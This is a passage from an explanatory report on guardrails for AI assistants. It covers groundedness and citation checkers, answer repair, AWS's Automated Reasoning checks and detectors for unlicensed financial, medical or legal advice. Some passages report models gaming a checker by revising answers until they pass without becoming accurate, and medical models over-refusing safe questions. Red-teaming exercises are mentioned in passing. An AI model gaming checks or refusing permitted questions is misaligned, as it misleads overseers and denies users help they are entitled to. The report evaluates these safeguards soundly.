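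Checking each claim separately seems to help. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the windowed check described above and compared it with other detectors on the 2,675 answers. The check caught 92% of the bad answers, against 61% for a commercial classifier from Vectara and 55% for LettuceDetect. Its precision was lower, at 78%, against 89% for Vectara and 91% for LettuceDetect. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7 raised recall to 99% but cut precision to 66%, so changing the judge can shift the balance between missed failures and false alarms even if the instructions stay the same. The check is also laborious, requiring 20 separate judgements for five claims and three windows.

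Many of these numbers depend on the original labels in RAGTruth, whose annotators missed a lot of errors. When other annotators rechecked 408 of its answers, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues relabelled the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many cases of unsupported or contradicted content. Studies that use the original labels, including *Grounding Probes*, must therefore count some correct flags as false alarms. The new labels may also be biased, in favour of checkers built on language models, because people reviewed only the answers where a language model's label differed from the original.

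### Checking citations

When an answer has citations, the checker can test each statement against the passages it cites instead of everything retrieved. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures for this.

*Citation recall* is the share of statements that have at least one citation and whose cited passages, taken together, entail them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations support it without any help. Written with φ = 1 for "entails" and φ = 0 otherwise, a citation *c* from the set *C* attached to statement *s* is irrelevant when

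$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

Suppose an answer makes three statements. The first cites passage A, which fully supports it. The second cites B, which fully supports it, and C, which adds nothing. The third cites D, which doesn't support it. Two of the three statements have full support, so citation recall is 67%. Only two of the four citations, A and B, count, so citation precision is 50%. If B and C had each supplied half of the evidence for the second statement, both would have counted, because removing either would have left the statement without full support. When a statement's citations don't fully support it even when combined, each scores zero, including any that supports most of the statement.

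An answer can be correct even if its cited sources don't support it. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues had the 2023 ChatGPT model answer ambiguous factual questions from memory, then used software to attach the closest Wikipedia passage to each statement. These answers contained nearly as many of the correct facts as answers written from retrieved passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was only 26.7%, against 73.6%. An operator that adds links after the model has written the answer may get a page that looks well sourced but whose links support little of it.

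The best-known test of this kind on medical answers, also from the early period, used an automated pipeline called SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built for *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* They took 1,200 pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five systems answered it with sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and checked each one against every source in the same answer. A statement passed if any one source supported it.

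To test the checker, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues collected the answers in January 2024, so the results are history:

| System | Web addresses that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
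| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links but left 31% of statements unsupported. Doctors reviewed 110 pairs of statements and sources from the search-equipped system that GPT-4 had judged unsupported, and they agreed with it on 105. Some of the unsupported statements came from the more than 20% of answers that gave no sources despite the instruction to do so. Support also depended heavily on the type of question. Nearly 80% of the system's answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, compared with about 30% for questions based on Reddit. A test built from an operator's own tidy web pages may therefore overstate how well its assistant handles questions from the public.

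A more recent test suggests that citation checking doesn't require the most expensive judge. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report on 25 topics and gave eight judges 624 pairs of claims and cited pages. In one pair, the claim called a Taylor series a finite sum while the cited textbook described an infinite one, so the page was on topic but didn't support the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for recognising factual support, 0.750, but cost about 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest judge, which scored 0.649. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.724 at less than twice the cheapest judge's cost. The sample was too small to distinguish reliably between any of the eight judges. Judges with similar F1 scores could also differ considerably in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good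 ones, so an operator needs to see both rates.

### Repairing a flagged answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues, whose scoring rule appears above, published the most detailed study in this report of what happens after a checker flags an answer. In August 2026 they reported an experiment on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. A trained detector based on Llama-2-13B flagged 916 of them. According to the original human labels, 740 of the flagged answers contained unsupported content and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 answers with unsupported content, which therefore never reached the repair stage. The detector came from the best of five training runs, one of which had failed outright, so a typical run would probably have flagged answers less accurately.

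The software split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, scored each one. The 3,014 claims that scored below 0.50 went to repair. The researchers compared three strategies:

- **Deletion** removed every failed claim.
- **Extraction** tried to replace the claim with the closest text from the source, and deleted it if the replacement failed a further check.
- **Rewriting** had a smaller model reword the claim. If the new wording failed the check, the software tried extraction, then deletion.

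The further check rejected any replacement with a number, date or name that wasn't in the source, and scored the new text again. One claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the date of arrest. Deleting the claim removed both details. Rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison", which is what an editor would have written. Extraction worked there too, but in another case it replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu.

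Three judge models then assessed every version. This table gives the share of the 916 answers in which each judge found unsupported content, and how much of the original survived:

| | No repair | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
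| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the strategies in the same order, with deletion best, though Llama's gap between extraction and rewriting was small enough to be due to chance. Their estimates of the benefit differed widely. Gemma flagged nearly every answer, including 97.7% of the clean answers before any repair, so its percentages are of little use. Even by Qwen's figures, more than half of the answers still had a problem after deletion.

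The repair software also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that had no errors according to the human labels. When it repaired answers by deleting claims, it removed an average of 2.69 claims from each of these answers it edited.

The main cause was the model that scored the claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the human labels. The model flagged 2,584 of these as unsupported, but only 1,035 were, a precision of 40.1%. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims but also wrongly flagged about 27% of the supported ones. Those mistakes accumulate over a whole answer. If an answer had eight supported claims, each with an independent 27% chance of being flagged, the chance that none would be flagged is 0.73⁸, or about 8%.

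A different threshold would not have solved the problem. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.10 raised precision only to 46.4% and reduced recall to 78.9%. A single threshold also suited some tasks better than others, sending 34.3% of the claims in summaries to repair but 49.6% of those in answers to questions, which are mostly what a public assistant writes.

Precision was probably somewhat higher than the measured 40.1%, because RAGTruth's original labels miss many errors. Some edits to answers labelled "clean" may have removed real mistakes. The study can't show how many did, and no human readers judged the quality of the repaired answers.

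Without such readers, scoring unfairly favors deletion. A common groundedness score is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. The pension draft scored one out of three. Deleting the two failed claims raises its score to one out of one, but the member no longer learns that early withdrawal carries a heavy tax or that the minimum age is about to rise. Deleting sentences at random would also tend to lower the share of answers in which a judge finds an error, because less text would remain to contain one.

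For this reason, a groundedness score needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness, such as the eligibility check in FACTS Grounding. Gao and colleagues measured correctness as well as citations, and found that an assistant could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first two sentences of the top passage, while leaving out much of the answer. An operator that repairs drafts should at least check that the repaired version still answers the question, and send the user to a person if it doesn't.

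### When the passage is the problem

A groundedness check compares an answer with the retrieved passages but doesn't test the passages themselves. Yu and colleagues designed their checker to treat the retrieved text as the only authority, so that an auditor can verify every verdict by looking at the documents. This makes sense for something like subscription terms, where the company's current document settles the matter. But the check cannot show whether the document is current, correct or about the right subject.

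*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three questions that a list of citations tends to blur: whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for this user and their purpose. A groundedness check tests only whether the source supports the claim. Whether a source is adequate depends on factors such as its date, the authority behind it and the people it covers, which may not be clear from the passage itself.

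If someone asks about a workplace pension and retrieval supplies a passage on the State Pension, a draft that repeats the passage's age limit will pass, just as one based on the 2009 leaflet would. The check can even introduce errors. If the model receives that leaflet but gives the correct age of 55 from its training, the checker will label the correct claim as contradicted, and an extraction repair may replace 55 with 50.

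## When can an answer be proved to follow from written rules?

A groundedness checker estimates whether a passage supports a claim. But some questions, such as whether a passenger may correct a ticket or an employee qualifies for parental leave, depend on written conditions. Once someone has put those conditions into formal logic, software can work out exactly what follows from them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an output guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks. It released a preview in December 2024 and the full product in August 2025. A language model turns the operator's policy document into logical rules, which people can review. When the assistant drafts an answer, language models translate the question and the draft into the same logic. A solver, a program that reasons about formulas, then tests whether the draft follows from the rules, conflicts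 with them or does neither.

### One rule about a ticket

The demonstration in AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* concerns a fictional airline. Passengers who want to correct the spelling of a name on a ticket must ask by email within 24 hours of buying it. Three variables are enough to express this rule:

| Variable | Possible values | Meaning |
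|---|---|---|
| allowed | true, false | The airline accepts the correction |
| method | EMAIL, AIRPORT, OTHER | How the passenger asks for it |
| hours | any number from 0 | Time between purchase and request |

With ⇒ for "if … then" and ∧ for "and", the rule becomes:

$$\text{allowed}\Rightarrow(\text{method}=\text{EMAIL})\wedge(\text{hours}\le 24)$$

Suppose a passenger asks to correct a misspelled surname at the airport, and the assistant drafts "No, you can't do that here." The translation has a premise, which is a fact from the question (method = AIRPORT), and a claim (allowed = false). The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the rule and the premise but make the claim false. "Allowed" would then have to be true, which the rule allows only if the method is EMAIL, but the premise fixes it as AIRPORT. No counterexample exists, so the claim follows from the rule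 and the premise, and the result is *Valid*.

If the assistant drafts "Yes, you can change it at the airport", the claim is `allowed = true`. No values satisfy the rule, the premise and this claim together, so the result is *Invalid*. AWS's demonstration returned this result for a similar answer, showed which rule caused it and suggested that the request would have to come by email.

In a less obvious case, a passenger emails 10 hours after buying the ticket and gets the draft "Yes, the airline will correct it." The solver returns *Satisfiable*, meaning that the claim could be true or false. The formula lists the conditions an accepted request must meet, but it doesn't guarantee that the airline accepts every request that meets them. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ ("if and only if") would make the answer *Valid*. The English rule can be read either way, so someone at the airline has to choose which reading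 to use.

The solver doesn't try values one at a time, which would never finish for a variable like "hours". It uses logic and arithmetic to rule out whole ranges at once. AWS researchers and academic co-authors set out the exact conditions for each result in An, Bayless and colleagues, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a later version of a paper that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title. Here *M* is the set of rules, *P* the premises, *C* the claim, ¬ means "not" and ⊨ means "logically entails":

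| Result | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The facts in the question conflict with the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The claim must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The claim must be true |
| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows | The claim depends on something unstated |

The service tests for Impossible first, because contradictory facts entail every claim and its opposite.

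A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 asks whether they can afford a park ticket in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The ordinary senior price is $35.75 with tax. Two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found a counterexample using credits, which visitors can buy for 60 cents each and spend as a dollar. Using credits cuts the senior discount from 40% to 25%, which looks like a bad deal, and both models dismissed the option without calculating it. But with 15 credits, the total falls to $35.34. Newer models may well get this right, but a solver's result doesn't depend on guessing which options to calculate.

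### Translating a whole policy

Real policies have far more than three variables. An and colleagues ran the service on a 274-page document and got 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. The service splits a document into short spans, and a language model writes variables and rules for each one. The service then merges the results, using embeddings to find variables that mean the same thing.

Review is optional, and AWS offers several tools for it. An automatic check flags unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers who don't know formal logic can read the rules as "if … then" sentences. The software builds these sentences from templates instead of using a language model, which could misdescribe the rules. Reviewers can also write test questions with expected results, or look at scenarios that the solver generates and mark any that could never happen. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning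 checks concepts*, a "fidelity report" links each rule to statements in the source document and scores how completely and accurately the rules represent it.

According to the same documentation, the descriptions of variables are the most important factor in translating questions and answers correctly. For example, if the description of "hours" lacks an instruction to convert days to hours, the model may not produce a usable translation of a passenger's message "I bought it two days ago".

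An and colleagues closely reviewed one policy, the airline Ryanair's refund rules. An early sentence rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both into unconditional rules, so the service labelled a correct answer about denied boarding "Impossible". Reviewers could fix that error by reading the document. They also found ambiguities that the document doesn't resolve, such as whether a passenger who takes a flight despite a five-hour delay is entitled to a refund.

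The review took several hours of work. On 62 test items, it raised the share of valid answers that the service confirmed from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only 18 of the items were bad answers, and a checker that let through 15% of bad answers would still catch all 18 about one time in twenty. Reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the items while making their corrections.

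### Translating each answer three times

The assistant's answers need translating too, and nobody can review those translations while a user waits. The service therefore has three language models translate the same question and answer, and uses the solver to compare the results. Two translations can look different and still be equivalent, as "hours ≤ 24" and "not (hours > 24)" are. For each pair of premise *P* and claim *C*, the confidence score is the share of the *k* translations *T* that support it:

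$$\text{confidence}(P,C)=\frac{\left|\{T: T\models(P\Rightarrow C)\ \text{and}\ T\not\models\neg P\}\right|}{k}$$

The condition *T* ⊭ ¬*P* excludes translations that contradict the premise, because any claim would follow from the contradiction. By default all three translations must agree. If they don't, the service reports that the text is ambiguous and gives no verdict on that pair. The whole check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

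An and colleagues tested this using the development portion of ConditionalQA, a collection of questions whose answers often hold only under stated conditions. That portion covers 59 documents. They kept 377 valid answers and assembled 186 bad ones, mostly by removing a condition from a valid answer, flipping a yes to a no, or merging contradictory answers. They ran every item three times because language models' outputs vary, which gave 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies.

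| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service, all three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 99.4% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 99.2% |
| AWS service, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 98.4% |
| Judge model, three verdicts agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT (repeated sampling) | 976 (86.3%) | 118 (21.1%) | 93.0% |
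| FACTS Grounding's whole-answer prompt | 991 (87.6%) | 274 (49.1%) | 83.8% |

### What the 99% measures

"Soundness" in the last column is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals:

$$1-\frac{10}{1689}=99.4\%$$

A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on soundness. One that approved 30 answers at random would wrongly approve about 10 of them and score 99.4%, the same as the service. The service did much better, with 169 of its 179 approvals correct, but the soundness figure alone doesn't show this. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because operators with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely a request is to get a wrong approval.

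For users, it matters more how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of 179 were, or 5.6%. The rate could be much lower in a live service, because a third of the test answers were bad and a good assistant's drafts should be right more often than that. When the judge model had to give three agreeing verdicts, 7.6% of its approved answers were wrong, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Requiring three translations to agree instead of one roughly halved the number of approvals but only lowered the share of wrong ones from 7.8% to 5.6%, so much of the gain in soundness came from approving fewer answers.

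However, 962 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 85%, went unconfirmed. An operator that sent out only confirmed answers would therefore withhold most of its valid ones. It could instead pass the unconfirmed answers to staff, or return the solver's findings to the assistant for revision. An and colleagues tried revision with policies from six businesses, and the share of answers that the service labelled Valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Because the same service gave the feedback and judged the revisions, some of those answers may have become better at passing its checks without becoming more accurate. A separate test addressed this concern, but with only 14 questions, all of which human annotators had marked as unanswerable. After up to ten rounds of revision, the service approved an answer to one of them, while a panel of judge models that gave its own feedback approved answers to nine.

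AWS's product announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" without naming a test or a measure. Most readers would take this to mean that the service recognises up to 99 of every 100 correct responses. In the paper's test, it recognised 15 of every 100, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. AWS may have meant soundness, or a result on a carefully reviewed policy, but a buyer can't tell which from the announcement.

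### What the solver takes for granted

The solver proves that a claim follows from formulas, but it cannot check whether those formulas mean the same as the policy, as the denied-boarding case shows, or the same as the answer. Suppose a passenger writes, "I emailed you the day after I bought the ticket." The time between the purchase and the email could be 10 hours or 40. If all three models record it as 24 hours, their results match, but the solver may then prove that a late request was in time.

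The solver also treats whatever the user says as true. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The service might return Valid for this claim if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

Some matters fall outside the rules. When a policy leaves a decision to staff, Satisfiable is the correct result and a person has to decide. The service doesn't test statements in the draft for which the policy has no variable, such as "you should buy a flexible ticket next time". It lists them separately and can still return Valid for the rest of the answer. The service doesn't block anything, so the operator's software has to read that list and act on it.

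An operator could send the untested statements to another checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that similarly splits the checking of reports on damaged medical devices. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers exactly, and scores free text by its similarity to the source. The system caught over 83% of invented dates, numbers and identifiers, and 72% of invented details in free text.

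Like any grounding check, the proof can't show that the document is current. Rules translated from the 2009 pension leaflet would give a valid proof that a 54-year-old can draw their pension, even though the leaflet is out of date.

### How faithful are the translations?

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested translation independently of AWS's product. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translated 227 rules from Texas law, 150 on traffic and 77 on wildlife, into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas for each rule. A mismatch means that at least one step changed the meaning.

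On the first attempt, the formulas matched for only 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The researchers then had a model find and repair the faulty step, redoing any later steps. In the best case, with GPT-5.2 translating and Claude diagnosing, this raised the match rate for the wildlife rules to 95%.

A match doesn't prove that the translation is right. If the first formula for the ticket rule omitted the 24-hour limit, the English version made from it would omit the limit too, and so would the second formula. To look for such cases, Amrollahi and colleagues used an entailment classifier to compare the original English with the reconstructed English. It labelled the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that had passed, against 28% of those that had failed. The classifier is unreliable on legal text, so 16% is not an exact error rate,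 but the solver's comparison clearly misses some errors.

AWS's three models each start from the original text, so an omission by one can't pass to the others as it does in a round trip. They can still misread the same phrase in the same way. The Texas rules that no repair could fix often had exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, or thresholds that depended on another quantity. All three are common in rules on tax, benefits and pensions.

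### Is it a guarantee?

AWS has described its Automated Reasoning checks in strong terms. In the preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), it offered "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate, and in the 2025 announcement it referred to "mathematically rigorous guarantees".

There is a fair case for this language, because the solver's step is exact and each Valid result comes with the rules behind it, so an auditor can repeat the proof with different software. A judge model's explanation doesn't allow such a check, and in the park example two of these explanations were fluent but wrong. Every formal proof about a real system also depends on a description of that system. This includes the proofs AWS has long used for cryptographic software, where few people object to the word "guarantee".

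But a cryptographic program is already written in a formal language. A policy and a chatbot's answer are both in English, and the translation is done by language models, the same components the guardrail is there to check. AWS warns in its documentation that this step "may contain errors". All ten wrong approvals in An and colleagues' test were marked Valid, which means the solver had a proof for each. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out that, in general, formal systems guarantee the proof but not the translation. Another study of legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026), found that models added assumptions absent from the source text, such as obligations that outlast a contract. Models also sometimes reported a definite verdict when the real solver, given the same code, returned a neutral one. AWS avoids that last problem by running the solver.

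So the translated claims are guaranteed to follow from the policy only if both translations are faithful and the user's facts are true. An operator can honestly promise this conditional guarantee. To promise that approved answers are correct, it would need to measure how often those conditions fail, using its own policy and users' questions.

The conditions are easier to meet when there is less prose to translate. In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, which applies automated reasoning to AI agents' tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts the rules, staff approve them, and the service blocks any call that breaks one. A tool call usually consists of named fields with values, much like the ticket variables above, so checking it should require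 little or no translation. The rules still come largely from English documents, and someone has to check that they mean what the company intended.

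## How is an assistant kept from giving advice it may not give?

The checks described so far compare a draft with its sources or with written rules, so they can pass advice that the assistant isn't permitted to give. Suppose a pension member asks which of two similar funds to choose, and the approved factsheets show that fund A charges 0.2% a year and fund B charges 0.9%. The answer "Fund A is the better buy for you" agrees with the factsheets, so a grounding check may well pass it.

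### Where information turns into advice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. Its guidance, *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, describes information as facts or figures, and advice as, in effect, a recommendation about what to do. A firm that provides facts is also giving advice if it comments on what they mean for the customer's decision, or selects them in a way that tends to steer that decision.

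Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define two kinds of statement as individualised medical advice in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. The first is a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results. The second is a recommendation fitted to the patient's needs, such as a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test or referral.

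An AI assistant may explain the law but not practise it, which requires a licence. A current US lawsuit concerns this limit. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) recounts that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and later wanted to reopen it. By Nippon's account, her lawyer declined, so she turned to ChatGPT. Nippon sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, the central question is whether OpenAI practised law without authorisation when ChatGPT suggested a legal strategy and generated documents to file in court.

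These invented pairs of sentences sit close to the line:

| Field | General information | Individualised advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | "Fund A charges 0.2% a year and fund B charges 0.9%." | "At 0.2% a year, fund A is the better buy for you." |
| Medicine | "Burning pain after meals can be a symptom of a stomach ulcer." | "Your burning pain after meals is probably a stomach ulcer." |
| Law | "A court can sometimes set aside a settlement that someone signed because of fraud." | "Your insurer misled you, so you should ask the court to set your settlement aside." |

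The same general statement can be information in one conversation and advice in another. If a patient has just described burning pain after meals and asked what is wrong, a general sentence about ulcers comes close to a diagnosis. The FCA's test is whether an impartial observer who knew the context and what passed between the parties would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the statement as advice. Under the FCA's guidance, if an investor asks for a recommendation, "any response is likely to be regarded ...".

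Advice is harder to spot when it comes from the choice of facts. An answer that mentions only fund A's low charges and fund B's worst year steers the member towards fund A, but it would pass a grounding check if every sentence were accurate and properly cited.

Adding a disclaimer doesn't necessarily stop a statement from counting as advice. One of the FCA's examples of advice is an adviser saying that an investment is a very good buy, but that they will leave the decision to the client because they don't know the client's current finances.

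Under UK financial law, an operator that checks only for *individualised* advice can also miss regulated advice. In one example from the FCA, a firm lists products by risk category and customers work out for themselves which category fits them. The firm makes no personal recommendation, but if it lacks the right authorisation, the list is still likely to be regulated advice because it rests on judgements about the merits of specific products. A website that explains types of investment in general terms is not giving regulated advice, according to the FCA's *Financial promotion and related activities* (2023). The operator therefore needs to know which definition of advice applies to it before anyone builds a detector.

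### Why word lists work poorly

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden phrases. A filter that blocks "you should" would stop "You should get your annual statement in April" but let through "At 0.2% a year, fund A is the better buy for you." Adding "better buy" to the list would catch that sentence but not other wordings of the same advice.

Alarming words can also lead medical models to refuse safe questions. *CLINIC* (2025), a set of tests for these models, checks for this with safe questions that contain words such as "kill", "overdose" and "fatal". One example is a question about how a drug kills bacteria.

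A list also fails when the advice builds up over several messages. Researchers at the investment firm BlackRock, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, generated conversations of 5 or 10 turns to test this. In some, the user pressed step by step towards an explicit recommendation. In others, no single reply was advice, but the replies taken together might imply an investment strategy. A judge model with instructions but no examples caught the following shares of the conversations labelled as investment advice:

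| | Step by step, short | Step by step, long | Spread out, short | Spread out, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| With six similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

Examples clearly helped with the harder kind of advice. But a language model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the reference labels, and some of them look debatable. In the published example of spread-out advice, the assistant explains yield, risk and diversification in general terms and never comments on what the user should do. A lawyer applying the FCA's guidance might well class that as information rather than advice. So some of the "missed" advice may reflect disagreement about what counts as advice. Li and colleagues also reported only the share of advice caught, so the examples may have increased false alarms.

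### A written definition and a sorted question

Any detector needs a written definition of what it should detect, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Borderline examples matter most, because people can disagree about how the definition applies to them.

Copying someone else's definition of advice is risky. The sample policy in *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying written safety policies, treats financial advice as a violation if it recommends specific investments or strategies without a disclaimer or an acknowledgement of risk, and it lists clear disclaimers among the signs of allowed content. "Fund A is the better buy for you, though all investments carry risk" would probably pass under that policy but would probably still be advice under the FCA's guidance. The rating scale in *NodeSyn* (2026) handles disclaimers better for medical answers. It separates answers that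 disclaim medical advice but then give specific instructions from those that disclaim it and give only general information.

People also disagree about how to apply a good definition. Vedadi and colleagues had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier dialogues, using the two-part definition above and a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely" advice. The students agreed 80% of the time. A detector can't be much more consistent than the people whose labels it is judged against, so an operator should measure their agreement first and rewrite the definition where they differ.

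With a definition in place, an input guardrail can sort questions by intent before the model drafts anything. The FCA's guidance gives a legal reason to do this, since a plain factual reply to a purely factual question may be no more than information. A pension provider might sort questions like this:

- "What is the minimum pension age?" asks for a fact, so the assistant answers it.
- "Should I take my pension at 55 or wait?" asks for a recommendation. The assistant says that it can't recommend either, sets out the general rules on both sides, and offers an appointment with an adviser.
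- "I'm 55 next month. When can I start, and is it worth it?" asks for both. The software splits it and handles each part separately.

The sorter also needs to read the earlier messages. For example, "What about the other one?" is a factual question after a discussion of application forms, but a request for advice after a discussion of which fund to pick.

Sorting questions before the assistant answers them isn't enough, because a model may volunteer a recommendation in reply to a factual question. Sorting can also wrongly reject a question that the assistant could have answered safely. For example, someone who writes "Should I use form A or form B to change my address?" needs a fact about forms, even though the question begins like a request for advice. A second check on the drafted answer catches some of what sorting misses, and lets the operator sort less strictly.

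### How general-purpose detectors performed in finance

An operator can download a ready-made safety classifier, and researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg tested whether that would be enough. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, first drew up 14 categories of risk for investment firms and their software suppliers:

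- **Information:** confidential disclosure, personal data, counterfactual narratives and defamation.
- **Finance:** impartiality and misconduct.
- **Conduct and scope:** discrimination, offensive language, irrelevance, non-financial advice, attempts to manipulate the system, and content likely to cause embarrassing headlines.
- **Context:** risks specific to a jurisdiction and risks specific to a product.

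The impartiality category is closest to this section's subject. It covers answers on whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, as well as rankings, price forecasts and broker suggestions, whether or not they are tailored to one person.

The data came from four red-teaming exercises on systems that answer financial questions. The exercises yielded 10,400 user inputs and 7,340 outputs. Annotators labelled 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs as risky. At least three trained annotators labelled most items, with the majority deciding the label. Subject experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

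The researchers ran four classifiers on this material, first with their standard instructions and then with instructions expanded to describe Bloomberg's categories:

| Guardrail | Risky inputs caught | Impartiality inputs caught | Risky outputs caught | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 32% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 5% | 11% | 0.5% |
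| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard, expanded | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, expanded | 23% | 35% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, expanded | 22% | 16% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, expanded | 35% | 73% | 25% | 32.8% |

Almost every setup let through questions like "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large US companies). The exception was ShieldGemma with expanded instructions. It caught 73% of the impartiality inputs but blocked about a third of the ordinary questions. It also missed three-quarters of the risky outputs, and more than four out of five outputs it flagged were fine.

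Developers trained these classifiers to recognise things like violence and hate speech, so it would be unfair to call them bad classifiers for missing other categories. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that this training is why adding a new list of categories to the instructions helped so little. A supplier can truthfully tell an operator that an assistant has a safety guardrail even if that guardrail was never trained to recognise investment advice.

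*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newer guardrails, designed to catch harmful prompts and responses in finance, medicine and law. "Fund A is the better buy for you" isn't harmful in that sense, so an operator would still have to test whether the guardrail catches advice the assistant may not give.

### Training a detector without real examples

A detector trained for one policy should do better, but before launch an operator has no real answers from its assistant to use as training data. Public collections of advice mostly contain sentences written by people, which differ from the long, hedged paragraphs that language models produce. Two recent methods use a language model to write the missing examples.

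In *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025), researchers from IBM and Princeton started with human-written texts and asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, what question each text might answer. They then put that question to the same model and kept its reply. For a sentence from a health article, this produced a reply on the same topic in the style of a chatbot.

A reply based on a labelled text may not fit the original label. When the researchers started from texts labelled as health advice, only 54% of the replies based on one collection, HealthE, still counted as advice, and 18% of those based on another. The rest gave general health information or were about something else.

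Labelling thousands of replies by hand would be slow, so an early version of the detector sorted them by predicted label, and software grouped similar replies into clusters. A person labelled only the reply at the centre of each cluster, and the rest of the cluster got the same label. In spot checks of the replies based on health texts, 87.5% to 90% of the labels were right. Most errors were health information labelled as advice, which is worrying because such errors train the detector to raise false alarms.

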